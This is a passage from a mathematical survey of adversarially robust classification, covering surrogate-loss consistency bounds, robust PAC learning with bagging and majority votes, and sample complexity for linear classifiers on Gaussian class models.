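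R(f, r) − R\*(r) ≤ K [R_φ(f, r) − R\*_φ(r)], where K = 2.618 / (φ(0) − C\*(1/2 − a)).

The number 2.618 is (3 + √5)/2. For two convex losses, K takes these values:

| Distance a from 1/2 | K for the hinge loss | K for the logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 13 | 130 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 523 |

As a shrinks, K grows like 1/a for the hinge loss and like 1/a² for the logistic loss.

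Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over two intervals of length 1 that lie at least 2r apart, with η = 1/4 on the left interval and η = 3/4 on the right. The adversary gains nothing by moving any input, so R\*(r) = 0.25 and a = 0.25. If the logistic surrogate risk is 0.005 above its minimum, the bound implies that the adversarial risk is at most 0.25 + 20 × 0.005 = 0.35.

The gap between the intervals is essential. Closing it gives the jump example from the table of failures, where η also stays 1/4 away from 1/2 everywhere, but the adversary can mix the two sides and create a tie. The condition therefore has to hold after the attack, and it's an open question which distributions guarantee that.

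For losses with C\*(1/2) < φ(0), we can set a = 0, which makes K the same for all distributions. For the ρ-margin loss this gives K = 5.2. The direct argument above proves the inequality with a factor of 1, so the general constant isn't the best possible for every loss.

A further, much weaker bound covers convex losses whenever the optimum is unique up to degeneracy, even if the attacked data comes arbitrarily close to a tie. For two equally likely normal classes with standard deviation 1, means 1.4 apart, and r = 0.2, an excess hinge risk of one in a million gives a bound of about 0.08 on the excess adversarial risk. An excess hinge risk of one in ten thousand gives a bound of 0.63, which is almost uninformative because R\*(r) is about 0.31 and so no classifier's excess can be more than 0.69. The paper attributes part of the constant to the method of proof and leaves open how far the bounds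 can be improved.

### Why checking one input at a time isn't enough

Before Frank and Niles-Weed's result, most work in this area studied calibration, which involves only one input at a time. A loss is adversarially calibrated if, for any input x and any probability η of a positive label there, every sequence of scores that drives the expected worst-case loss at x to its minimum also drives the expected adversarial error at x to its minimum.

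Without an adversary, calibration and consistency are equivalent, because we can choose the best score at each input separately and combine the choices into one function. An adversary can move each input anywhere within a small ball, and the balls around neighbouring inputs overlap, so the best scores for one input may be bad for its neighbour.

On the island distribution, every label is certain, so the adversarial error at any single input can be reduced to 0 by giving its whole ball the right label. But the lowest adversarial risk at r = 0.01 is 0.04, because inputs near the boundary need conflicting labels at the same points. When a sequence drives the total surrogate risk to its minimum, the loss at some of these inputs stays well above the minimum for that input alone. Calibration doesn't apply there, because it only concerns sequences that are nearly optimal at the given input.

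Meunier and colleagues proved that calibration is necessary for consistency, and that a calibrated loss must not have 0 among its best scores at η = 1/2, which is equivalent to C\*(1/2) < φ(0). They also proved that this condition is sufficient for calibration when the loss is decreasing, is strictly decreasing near 0, and works without an adversary. Over all functions, calibration and consistency therefore have the same test, but proving that calibration implies consistency required the separate argument about optimal attacks.

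### Restricted model classes

In practice, training searches a restricted model class H, for example all linear scores with bounded weights, rather than all functions. A loss is H-consistent if every sequence in H whose adversarial surrogate risk approaches its minimum over H also has adversarial risk approaching its minimum over H. H-calibration is the corresponding condition at each input separately.

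Zhong's thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, traces the study of H-calibration under attack to Bao, Scott and Sugiyama. They showed that convex losses aren't calibrated for linear models in this setting and gave conditions under which certain non-convex losses are. Awasthi, Frank, Mao and colleagues extended the analysis to non-linear classes, pointed out that H-calibration is necessary but not sufficient for H-consistency, and added conditions under which calibrated losses are consistent. According to the 2022 paper by Frank and Niles-Weed, the same team found a natural class of linear functions for which no surrogate evaluated at the worst nearby point is consistent.

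In a restricted class, one of the two properties can hold without the other, as this example shows. Let the score be f(x) = wx with w between −1 and 1, and let r = 0.1. All labels are positive. The input is 0.2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. A positive w is right only on the input 0.2, and a negative w is right only on −1, so the lowest adversarial risk in this class is 0.4, which any positive w achieves.

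Now train with the ρ-margin loss and ρ = 1:

| w | Loss at 0.2 | Loss at −1 | Surrogate risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |

The lowest surrogate risk in the class is 0.64, at w = −1, which has the higher adversarial risk. The loss is calibrated at both inputs, so minimising the expected loss at either one alone gives it the more probable label. But the same weight determines the predictions at both inputs, and the choice of weight can reduce the loss by much more for the group further from 0. The ρ-margin loss is therefore not consistent over this class, although it is consistent over all functions. This problem can occur without an adversary, but attacks make it worse by reducing the small margin at 0.2.

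Zhong's thesis collects bounds that take the model class H into account. An H-consistency bound limits how far a model's target risk is above the best in H, given how far its surrogate risk is above the best in H. Such a bound applies even to a model that is only approximately optimal, whereas consistency only describes the limit. The thesis covers linear models and neural networks with one hidden layer, and gives adversarial bounds for the ρ-margin loss. It also proves that, for most common model classes, no useful bound of this kind holds for all distributions when the surrogate is a convex loss or the plain sigmoid loss at the worst nearby point. Assumptions about label noise allow stronger results.

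The bounds contain a correction called the minimizability gap. For the surrogate, this is the lowest risk in H minus the average of the lowest losses that H can achieve at each input separately. In the example, the separate minima are 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.58, so the gap is 0.64 − 0.58 = 0.06. The gap doesn't shrink with better training, so a model can satisfy a bound that includes it, minimise the surrogate exactly, and still have the wrong sign for w.

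Some disagreement between these papers comes from how they treat a score of exactly 0. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, and later Awasthi and colleagues, counted it as an error for both labels. Meunier and colleagues objected that this makes convex losses inconsistent even without an adversary. If all inputs are at one point and the labels are equally likely, a score of 0 minimises any convex loss, and under this convention its error is 1 instead of 1/2. Convex losses are still inconsistent under attack if the convention is changed, because the scores in the uniform-ball example are never 0.

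### The price of giving up convexity

Replacing a convex loss with the ρ-margin or shifted sigmoid loss removes the surrogate gap over all functions but makes the numerical search harder. With a linear score and a convex loss, the adversarial objective is convex in the weights, because the maximum of convex functions is convex, so any local minimum is global. The ρ-margin loss is not convex. In the example with two groups of inputs, gradient descent on this loss from a small positive w stops at w = 1, where the surrogate risk is 0.94, although a negative w achieves 0.64. The classifier at w = 1 happens to be the more robust one, but only because the surrogate risk is lower for the less robust classifier.

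Flat regions are another obstacle. The ρ-margin loss is constant for α < 0, so the examples that most need correcting, those the adversary can push to a clearly wrong score, contribute nothing to the gradient. The shifted sigmoid loss is never completely flat, but at α = −10 and a shift of 1 its slope has a magnitude of only about 0.00002, compared with almost exactly 1 for the logistic loss. The scores that minimize the shifted sigmoid loss are also infinite, so training never reaches a minimum.

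Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. If the weights of a linear score are unrestricted, we can multiply them by a large constant, which turns the ρ-margin loss on the sample into the count of adversarial errors, apart from scores of exactly 0. An algorithm that could always minimise the ρ-margin loss would therefore also minimise the count of errors, which is the intractable problem that surrogate losses are meant to avoid. For neural networks, the objective isn't convex in the weights even with the logistic loss, so using a non-convex loss is less of a disadvantage. But training can still get stuck in the flat regions of the loss, and the consistency theorems don't cover that case.

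## Distribution-free guarantees from a finite sample

The consistency of a loss function concerns a known distribution, so it doesn't tell us how much data a learner needs. PAC theory does, for a learner that competes with a fixed class H of classifiers. Let R_H(r) be the lowest adversarial risk in H, or the infimum if no classifier attains it. H is robustly PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size n at which some learner achieves

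R(f̂, r) ≤ R_H(r) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. In the realizable case, we assume that some classifier in H has an adversarial risk of 0. The agnostic case makes no such assumption.

The benchmark R_H(r) can be far above R\*(r), the robust optimum over all classifiers. On the island distribution at r = 0.01, R\*(r) is 0.04. If H contains only classifiers with at most one label change, the best one labels every point positive, and R_H(r) is 0.1. A PAC learner for H may then stay 0.06 above the robust optimum no matter how large the sample is.

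### VC dimension

A class H shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some classifier in H produces those labels. The VC dimension v is the size of the largest set that H shatters. The class of rules "positive from the point b onwards" has v = 1, because no rule in it can label the left point of a pair positive and the right point negative. The class of all classifiers has infinite VC dimension.

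By Sauer's lemma, a class H of VC dimension v can produce at most about (eq/v)^v different label patterns on q inputs, which is far fewer than 2^q when q is large. Because of this, when v is finite, H can be PAC learned for ordinary error by returning any classifier in H with the fewest errors on the sample. If v is infinite, H is not PAC learnable for ordinary error.

### A class of VC dimension 1 that defeats robust training

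Robust empirical risk minimisation (robust ERM), the natural extension to attacks, returns a classifier in H with the fewest adversarial errors on the sample. It is an idealised form of adversarial training. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that robust ERM and every other proper learner, meaning one that must return a classifier from H, can fail even when v = 1.

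For a sample of 100, their construction uses 300 inputs whose balls of radius r don't overlap. For each choice of 100 of these inputs, H contains one classifier, which labels every point positive except one in each of the 100 chosen balls. These negative points are never at the centre of a ball, and no two classifiers share any of them. The VC dimension is 1, because if one classifier labels two points negative, no classifier labels only one of them negative.

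Now let all labels be positive and let the data be uniform on 200 of the 300 inputs. The classifier whose negative points lie in the other 100 balls has an adversarial risk of 0. But the sample contains at most 100 of the 200 inputs, and any classifier the learner returns is vulnerable at 100 of the 300. The learner can get zero adversarial error on the sample by returning a classifier that is vulnerable only at inputs outside it, but the sample has no information about which of those inputs are among the 200. On average over the possible choices of the 200, at least 50 of the vulnerable inputs are among them, so the expected adversarial risk is at least 50/200 = 25%.

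For every n, the same argument gives a choice of inputs for which the adversarial risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues then combined the constructions for all n into one class, in which the classifiers built for one sample size are wrong on the inputs used for every other size. The VC dimension is still 1, but no amount of data is enough for a proper learner.

VC dimension depends on the label patterns a class can produce at fixed inputs, whereas an adversarial error depends on the labels throughout a ball around the input. Robust ERM does work when the patterns of adversarial error have finite VC dimension. For the rules "positive from b onwards", that dimension is 1 at every radius r. The class in the counterexample is very artificial, and Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learners also fail for neural network classes of practical interest.

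### Learning by majority vote

An improper learner, which may return a classifier outside H, easily avoids this problem. For example, it can return the majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class built for n = 100. No two of them label the same point negative, so the majority vote is positive everywhere and has an adversarial risk of 0.

Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension v and every kind of perturbation. In the realizable case, their learner runs robust ERM on small subsets of the sample, each of a size proportional to v. It combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which repeatedly adds a classifier that does well where the current ones do badly. At every perturbation of every training example, at least 5/9 of the classifiers then vote correctly.

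A random selection of these voters still has a correct majority everywhere if its size is of order v\*, the dual VC dimension. To define v\*, we swap the roles of inputs and classifiers: it is the largest number of classifiers in H for which the inputs produce every combination of votes. The final vote therefore depends on only about v·v\* training examples, and the rest of the sample serves as a test set. This gives a sample size of order

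(v·v\*/ε) log(v·v\*/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ).

For linear rules, v\* is proportional to v, but in general it can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, so the bound can be exponential in v.

A classical way to get bounds linear in v is to predict the test input's label from a one-inclusion graph, which is built on the training inputs and the test input together. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro explain in *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) why this method fails under attack. The learner receives only a perturbed version of the test input, so it can no longer treat that input as interchangeable with the training inputs. Different perturbations also produce different graphs, which may give different predictions. The researchers built a modified graph that yields an optimal learner for each class and adversary, and conjectured that VC dimension bounds the sample size it needs.

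### Bagging

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) confirmed the conjecture with a much simpler learner. This learner uses bagging, which draws many random resamples of the training data, trains a classifier on each, in this case with robust ERM, and takes a majority vote.

A single robust ERM classifier may err somewhere in many of the balls, as in the counterexample. But to make the vote wrong, the adversary must find a single point where at least half of the classifiers are wrong. Suppose we fix in advance where the adversary moves each input. Learning against this fixed rule is an ordinary problem with VC dimension at most v, so the average classifier makes few errors. This holds for every fixed rule, including the one that moves each input to the point where the most classifiers are wrong. In the realizable case, the resulting sample size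 is of order (v + log(1/δ))/ε. In the agnostic case, Montasser's bound on the excess over R_H(r) has an extra factor of log² n under the square root.

Shortly afterwards, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) removed that factor. Its method, binomial bagging, includes each training example in a subsample with probability 1/2 and takes the vote over all 2^n subsamples. The proof for the realizable case leaves out each of the n examples in turn. We suppose that for q of them, an adversary can fool the vote trained on the rest. For each of these q examples, we fix one point in its ball where that vote is wrong.

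1. At that point, at least half of the classifiers trained without the example are wrong. Half of all subsamples omit the example, so at least a quarter of all classifiers are wrong there.
2. The average classifier is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q points. This is only possible if at least 1/16 of the classifiers are wrong at q/5 points or more.
3. By Sauer's lemma, the classifiers have at most (eq/v)^v patterns of error on the q points. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must then come from at least 1/(16(eq/v)^v) of the subsamples.
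4. A classifier trained on an example is correct throughout that example's ball. Every subsample with this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 examples, and at most a share 2^(−q/5) of subsamples do.

Steps 3 and 4 together give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/v)^v, which is impossible for q > 60v. The vote therefore makes at most 60v leave-one-out mistakes for any n, and its expected adversarial risk is at most about 60v/n. The proof uses only one point per example, so the bound holds even though each ball contains infinitely many points.

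In the agnostic case, even the best classifier makes errors, and a fixed majority threshold is too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the share of positive votes at each point and choose the cut-off on a held-out third of the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner achieves

R(f̂, r) ≤ R_H(r) + C[√(R_H(r)·(v + log(1/δ))/n) + (v + log(1/δ))/n],

where C is the same constant for all classes, distributions and adversaries.

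### Sample sizes

Up to constants, the required sample sizes are therefore

- (v + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case
- (v + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case.

These match the lower bounds for ordinary PAC learning, which is the special case r = 0, so no bound that covers all adversaries can be better. For v = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, with natural logarithms and every constant set to 1, the successive bounds give:

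| Bound | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019, largest possible v\* (2,047) | 5.3 million | 14 billion |
| Montasser, 2026 | 292 | 730,000 |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026 | 292 | 5,842 |

If the best classifier in H has an adversarial risk of 0.1, the more detailed formula gives about 1,090.

The true constants aren't 1. With the 60v from the short proof, guaranteeing an expected adversarial risk of 0.05 takes about 12,000 examples, not 292. The formulas are more useful for showing how n depends on ε and δ:

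| ε | δ | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 246 | 4,921 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 292 | 5,842 |
| 0.05 | 0.000001 | 476 | 9,526 |
| 0.025 | 0.01 | 584 | 23,368 |

δ enters only through log(1/δ), so making failure ten thousand times less likely increases the sample by 63%. Halving ε doubles the realizable sample size and quadruples the agnostic one. The logarithm appears because the probability of a misleading sample falls exponentially with n. For example, a classifier with an adversarial risk above ε gets through n independent examples without an error with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below δ once n exceeds log(1/δ)/ε.

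Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more samples than standard learning in this worst-case sense. On a particular distribution it can still need many more, as with two normally distributed classes in many dimensions.

### Computation and access to the perturbations

The 2019 learner calls robust ERM about n^v times and needs time and memory of order n^(v·v\*). Montasser's version of bagging needs only about v\* + log(1/δ) calls, which can run in parallel. He also proved that the dependence on v\* is unavoidable for learners that use robust ERM as a black box. For some classes, any such learner that makes fewer than v\* calls has an adversarial risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how much data it has. When v = 10, the number of calls needed can be 2,047. With fewer than v\* calls, there are always two points with opposite correct labels on which all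 the returned classifiers agree, so no combination of them can distinguish the two points.

Exact binomial bagging is computationally infeasible, since 292 examples have about 10^88 subsamples. In the realizable case, on the order of v\* + log(n/δ) random subsamples are enough for each vote that the full method combines.

All these learners must be given the set of perturbations the adversary can use, because robust ERM has to check whether a classifier errs anywhere in a training example's ball. Montasser cites earlier work that builds robust ERM from weaker tools, such as an attack procedure or an ordinary non-robust learner. The theorems assume that robust ERM finds an exact minimiser, which adversarial training of a neural network doesn't guarantee.

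### From a fixed class to all classifiers

We can get from R_H(r) to R\*(r) by letting the class grow with the sample. Let H_n have VC dimension v_n, with v_n/n tending to 0. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound then implies that the learner's adversarial risk gets arbitrarily close to the lowest in H_n. The learner is robustly consistent if this lowest risk also tends to R\*(r) for every distribution, at the same fixed r. Approximating the optimal classifier in the ordinary sense isn't enough, because a classifier that differs from it with probability zero can still have an adversarial risk of 1.

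Some published results come close to this condition. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) proves that continuous score functions can get arbitrarily close to the lowest adversarial risk for a convex loss. But when the robust optimum isn't unique up to degeneracy, getting close to that minimum doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal adversarial classification risk.

*Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) bounds both the finite-sample error and the approximation error of neural networks that grow with the sample size n. The benchmark contains only these networks and functions of a given smoothness, not all classifiers. For classification, the bound is of order n^(−α/(2d+3α)) + r, where α measures smoothness and d is the number of input coordinates. At a fixed attack radius, r doesn't shrink as n grows.

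However, the condition can be proved directly for a simple sequence of classes. Let H_n contain every classifier that is constant on each cell of a partition. The partition consists of a large cube divided into small equal cells, with everything outside the cube as one more cell. As n grows, the cube grows and the cells shrink.

A classifier f protects a positive or negative example if it labels the example's whole ball correctly. For any f, we can choose a closed and bounded set of protected positive inputs and another of protected negative inputs that together leave out only a tiny probability of protected examples. The union of the balls around the chosen positives is closed and bounded, and so is the union around the chosen negatives. The two unions don't overlap, since f labels them differently, so they are some distance τ > 0 apart. Once the cells have a diameter below τ and the cube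 is large enough, no cell touches both unions. Some classifier in H_n then labels both correctly, and its adversarial risk exceeds that of f by at most the probability left out.

The lowest adversarial risk in H_n therefore tends to R\*(r) for every distribution on vectors of real numbers, which means that robustly consistent learners exist at exactly radius r, without any slack. Bagging isn't even necessary here. With s cells, H_n has only 2^s members, and Hoeffding's inequality applied to all of them shows that robust ERM comes within

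2√((s log 2 + log(2/δ))/(2n))

of the best classifier in H_n with probability at least 1 − δ. This tends to 0 if s/n does. Finding the minimiser is a matching problem like the one in adversarial pruning, except that two examples with opposite labels now conflict if the adversary can move both into the same cell. On the two parallel segments exactly 2r apart, where the pruned 1-nearest-neighbour rule never exceeds an expected astuteness of 0.52, this learner approaches the optimal 0.6.

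The learner has little practical use in high dimensions, since cells of side 0.1 divide even a ten-dimensional unit cube into ten billion cells. The sample size it needs also depends on τ, which the user doesn't know.

If inputs are one-dimensional and lie between 0 and 1, a single sample size works for every distribution. A classifier's protected positives and protected negatives are more than 2r apart, so they can alternate at most 1/(2r) times. A classifier with at most that many label changes can protect the same examples. The class of such classifiers has a VC dimension of at most 1/(2r) + 1, and its lowest adversarial risk equals R\*(r) for every distribution. At r = 0.025 this bound is 21, and the agnostic formula gives about 10,000 examples for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, again ignoring constants.

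In two dimensions, no such sample size exists at exactly radius r. The counterexample starts with 100n points on a horizontal line and a coin flip for each. If the coin lands heads, a positive input goes at distance r directly above the point. Otherwise, a negative input goes at distance r directly below it. The data distribution is uniform on these inputs. The ball of radius r around each input touches the line only at that input's point, so balls on opposite sides of the line never meet. Inputs on the same side have the same label, so some classifier has an adversarial risk of 0. But the adversary can move each input to its point on the line, and a learner with n examples has no information about the correct label at 99% or more of these points. Its expected adversarial risk, averaged over the coin flips, is therefore at least 0.495, so its expected risk must be at least this high for some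 fixed outcome of the flips.

The example is a case of what Montasser and colleagues call robust shattering, which they use to prove lower bounds on sample size. The example works only because the adversary can just reach the line. With a slack γ in the radius, the adversary can't reach the line, so the example doesn't contradict the earlier sample-size bound for the pruned 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which holds for every distribution on a cube.

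## Linear and margin-based classifiers in solvable models

The robustly consistent learner that divides the input space into cells needs a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. A linear classifier has only one weight per coordinate, and we can write down the best attack on it exactly. For some distributions, such as two normally distributed classes, we can also calculate the optimal robust error and how far a learner's robust error stays above it.

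### The worst-case margin

A linear classifier labels an input x as positive when w·x + b > 0, where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of the coordinates of x, each multiplied by its weight. With labels y = ±1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the predicted label is correct.

An adversary who adds a vector z to x changes the margin by y(w·z). The dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value that w·z can take when z has length at most 1. An attack of length at most r can therefore lower the margin by r‖w‖\* and no more, which leaves a worst-case margin of

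y(w·x + b) − r‖w‖\*.

If this is positive, the classifier is correct throughout the ball of radius r around x.

The dual norm depends on how we measure the attack. For Euclidean attacks, it is the Euclidean length of w. If the adversary may change every coordinate by up to r (a maximum-norm attack), the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. With w = (3, 4) and r = 0.1, the Euclidean attack lowers the margin by 0.5 and the maximum-norm attack lowers it by 0.7. The difference grows with the dimension. For example, 10,000 weights of 0.01 have a Euclidean length of 1 but add up to 100.

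### Adversarial training and the largest margin

For a linear classifier, adversarial training minimises the average of φ(y(w·x + b) − r‖w‖\*) over the training examples, where φ is the surrogate loss. With this formula, training does not need to search for the worst input.

Suppose some linear classifier has a positive worst-case margin at every training point, so that the sample is robustly separable. Multiplying its weights by an ever larger constant then drives the logistic loss to 0. The weights grow without limit, but their direction can still converge. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, show that gradient descent with small steps and b = 0 converges to the direction of the solution of this problem:

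minimise the Euclidean length of w, subject to y(w·x) − r‖w‖\* ≥ 1 for every training example.

At r = 0 this is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point. For Euclidean attacks, the solution has the same direction at every r for which the sample is robustly separable. If the nearest training point is at distance m from the boundary, the constraint requires w to have length at least 1/(m − r), so the shortest w is the one with the largest m. Adversarial training therefore gives the same classifier as ordinary training.

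Maximum-norm attacks change the maximum-margin solution. With one positive example at (2, 1) and one negative at (−2, −1), the ordinary maximum-margin weights are proportional to (2, 1). At attack radius r = 0.5, they are proportional to (1.5, 0.5). At r = 1, the second weight is 0 because the adversary can move the second coordinate of both examples to 0.

### Two normal classes on a line

Let positives be normally distributed with mean μ and negatives with mean −μ, both with standard deviation σ. A share π of all examples is positive, and r is less than μ. Consider the classifier that answers "positive" above a threshold t. The adversary moves positives down by r and negatives up by r, so the adversarial risk is

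π Φ((t − (μ − r))/σ) + (1 − π)[1 − Φ((t + (μ − r))/σ)],

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. This is the ordinary error for two classes with means ±(μ − r). At the best threshold the two weighted densities are equal. Taking logarithms of that equation gives

t = σ² log((1 − π)/π) / (2(μ − r)).

With equally likely classes the logarithm is 0, and the threshold stays at 0 for every r. With μ = σ = 1 and 80% positives, it moves from −0.69 at r = 0 to −1.39 at r = 0.5:

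| Classifier | Ordinary error | Adversarial risk at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold −0.69 (Bayes) | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Threshold −1.39 (robust optimum) | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| "Positive" everywhere | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Under attack, the Bayes classifier does worse than a classifier that always predicts the same label. The adversary can cause every example within r of the threshold to be misclassified, so moving the threshold to where there are fewer positives reduces the error under attack.

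The calculation finds the best threshold but doesn't compare it with classifiers that change label more than once. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proved that no such classifier does better. Among all sets with a given probability under a normal distribution, half-lines gain the least probability when enlarged by r. We can replace a classifier's negative region with a half-line that has the same probability among positives, and its positive region with a half-line that has the same probability among negatives. Neither replacement increases the error under attack. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best test between two distributions, the two half-lines cover the whole line. Shrinking them until they no longer overlap gives a single threshold whose risk is no higher than the original classifier's.

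The result extends to d coordinates when the noise has variance 1 in every direction and the attack is Euclidean. If the class means are μ and −μ, with r < ‖μ‖, the robust Bayes-optimal classifier is the ordinary Bayes classifier for means multiplied by 1 − r/‖μ‖. The boundary keeps its direction and moves only if one class is more likely than the other. A learner can therefore approach the lowest ordinary error and the lowest adversarial risk at once when the classes are equally likely, but otherwise no classifier achieves both, however much data or computing power is available.

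A third class makes the robust optimum less stable. Dobriban and colleagues show that it can then jump when the parameters change slightly. They also give an example, with 30% of the data in a middle class and 35% in each of two outer classes, where a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower adversarial risk than the Bayes classifier.

### Robust learning can need far more data

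These formulas use the true means, which a learner has to estimate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples this takes with and without an adversary. The two classes are equally likely and normally distributed with means ±θ, where θ has Euclidean length √d. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), and the attacks are bounded in maximum norm.

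Under these assumptions one training example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%, with high probability. The learner simply uses w = yx as its weights. For an adversarial risk of at most 1%, it can average yx over n examples, where n is at least a constant times

r²√d

for r between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.

A rough calculation explains this number. Each weight equals the true coordinate of θ plus noise of size σ/√n. The average margin w·θ is about d. An attack lowers the margin by r times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise accounts for about rdσ/√n of that reduction. That amount stays below d only if n exceeds r²σ², which is of order r²√d for the largest allowed σ. The errors in the weights mostly cancel in an ordinary test, but an adversary can exploit the error in every coordinate at once.

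At a fixed r, going from 10,000 coordinates to a million multiplies the required sample by ten, while one example is still enough for low ordinary error. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learner can do much better. Every learner's expected adversarial risk is at least (1 − 1/d)/2 if θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, σ is of order d^(1/4), and n is below a constant times r²√d/log d. In high dimensions and at small fixed r, the lowest adversarial risk achievable with a known θ is close to 0, so nearly all of this risk comes from the lack of data.

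The gap in sample size depends on the distribution. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, and linear learners again need many more examples under attack. But a classifier that first rounds each attacked coordinate to +1 or −1 needs no more examples than ordinary learning does, because a small perturbation can't change a coordinate's sign. In this model, then, the extra data is needed only if the classifier has to be linear.

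### The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

Schmidt and colleagues assumed a particular separation between the classes and, for the lower bound, a random mean. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) removed both assumptions in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*. They allowed any mean μ, any invertible covariance matrix Σ and attacks measured in any norm, but still assumed that the two classes are normally distributed and equally likely.

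The best attack shifts both class means towards each other by a vector z with ‖z‖ ≤ r, chosen to minimise

(μ − z)·Σ⁻¹(μ − z).

The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, s, is twice the square root of this minimum and measures the distance between the shifted means in units of the noise. The robust Bayes-optimal classifier is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z), and R\*(r) = 1 − Φ(s/2).

Two problems with the same ordinary ratio can have very different robust Bayes risks. Suppose Σ is the identity matrix and a maximum-norm adversary has radius 6/√d. In the first problem, every coordinate of the mean vector is 6/√d. In the second, the mean vector is (6, 0, …, 0). Both vectors have length 6, so the Bayes risk is about one in a billion in each problem. The adversary can move the first mean to 0, which makes R\*(r) equal to 1/2. It can shorten the second mean by only 6/√d, so R\*(r) stays close to one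 in a billion when d is large.

Dan and colleagues' learner estimates μ and Σ by the sample mean of yx and its sample covariance, and puts the estimates into the formula for the optimal weights. If s is bounded away from 0, its excess over R\*(r) is at most of order

s e^(−s²/8) d/n.

They also proved that no learner can guarantee an excess risk below order e^(−s²/8) d/n for all normal classes with the same s, up to lower-order terms in the exponent. The estimated weights are off by about √(d/n), but the risk is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the weights raises the risk only by the square of that error. The bound holds with probability tending to 1 as n grows. Since the benchmark is the lowest risk of any classifier, the learner is robustly consistent on this family at exactly radius r.

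Ordinary learning also has an excess of order d/n, but with a larger signal-to-noise ratio in the exponent. For Euclidean attacks and unit noise, the ratio is 2‖μ‖ in ordinary learning and 2(‖μ‖ − r) in robust learning. If ‖μ‖ = 3 and r = 1, the exponential factor is e^2.5 ≈ 12 times larger for robust learning, which therefore needs roughly 12 times as many examples to reach the same excess. With the same r and ‖μ‖ = 10, the factor is about 13,000 times larger. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, the mean, measured in units of the noise, grows like d^(1/4), so the gap widens with the dimension. However, they count the examples needed for an error of 1% rather than for a given excess, so the two comparisons aren't identical.

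Simple averaging, the rule that Schmidt and colleagues used, isn't consistent in general. Its weights converge to μ, but the best weights under maximum-norm attacks are different. For example, with 50 coordinates, unit noise, r = 0.1 and a mean of 1.1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in all the others, the optimal classifier uses only the first coordinate and has an adversarial risk of 15.9%. Averaging has a risk of 19.9% even with unlimited data, because it also gives weight to the other 49 coordinates, whose signal the adversary can erase. In a simulation of this kind by Dan and colleagues, the excess risk of averaging levelled off above 0, while that of their own learner kept falling.

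### When the dimension grows with the sample

All of these excess risks vanish when d is fixed and n grows. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi instead let n and d grow together, with n/d fixed. This requires scaling the attack radius r, which they make proportional to the length of μ because an adversary who can move inputs by 2μ can make either class look like the other. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) explains that, in a related model, an attack that grows more slowly has no effect in the limit, and one that grows faster can change any label.

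When each class is normally distributed, the adversarial risk of a linear classifier through the origin depends on only three numbers: w·μ, the dual norm of w, and the standard deviation of w·x within a class. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi calculate the limits of these numbers for adversarial training by solving an optimisation problem with a few variables. These limits are exact, whereas most learning theory gives only upper bounds.

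They also find the threshold for n/d below which the sample is almost certainly robustly separable. For Euclidean attacks with ‖μ‖ = 1 and unit noise, their formula gives a threshold of about 3.7 examples per coordinate at r = 0 and about 1.5 at r = 0.5. Below the threshold, training leads to the robust maximum-margin classifier, which makes no adversarial errors on the sample but can make many on new inputs.

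The averaging rule shows why an excess remains, because we can work out its limit by hand. With n examples its weights are μ plus noise whose squared length is about d/n. For Euclidean attacks the risk depends on the angle between w and μ, which doesn't shrink to 0 while n/d is fixed. With ‖μ‖ = 1, r = 0.5 and equal classes, R\*(r) is 30.9%, and the limits are:

| n/d | Adversarial risk | Excess over R\*(r) |
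|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8% | 10.9 points |
| 10 | 32.5% | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 31.0% | 0.2 points |

A million examples in a million dimensions are therefore no better than a thousand examples in a thousand dimensions. This is compatible with robust consistency, which is defined for a fixed distribution, and so a fixed d, as n grows.

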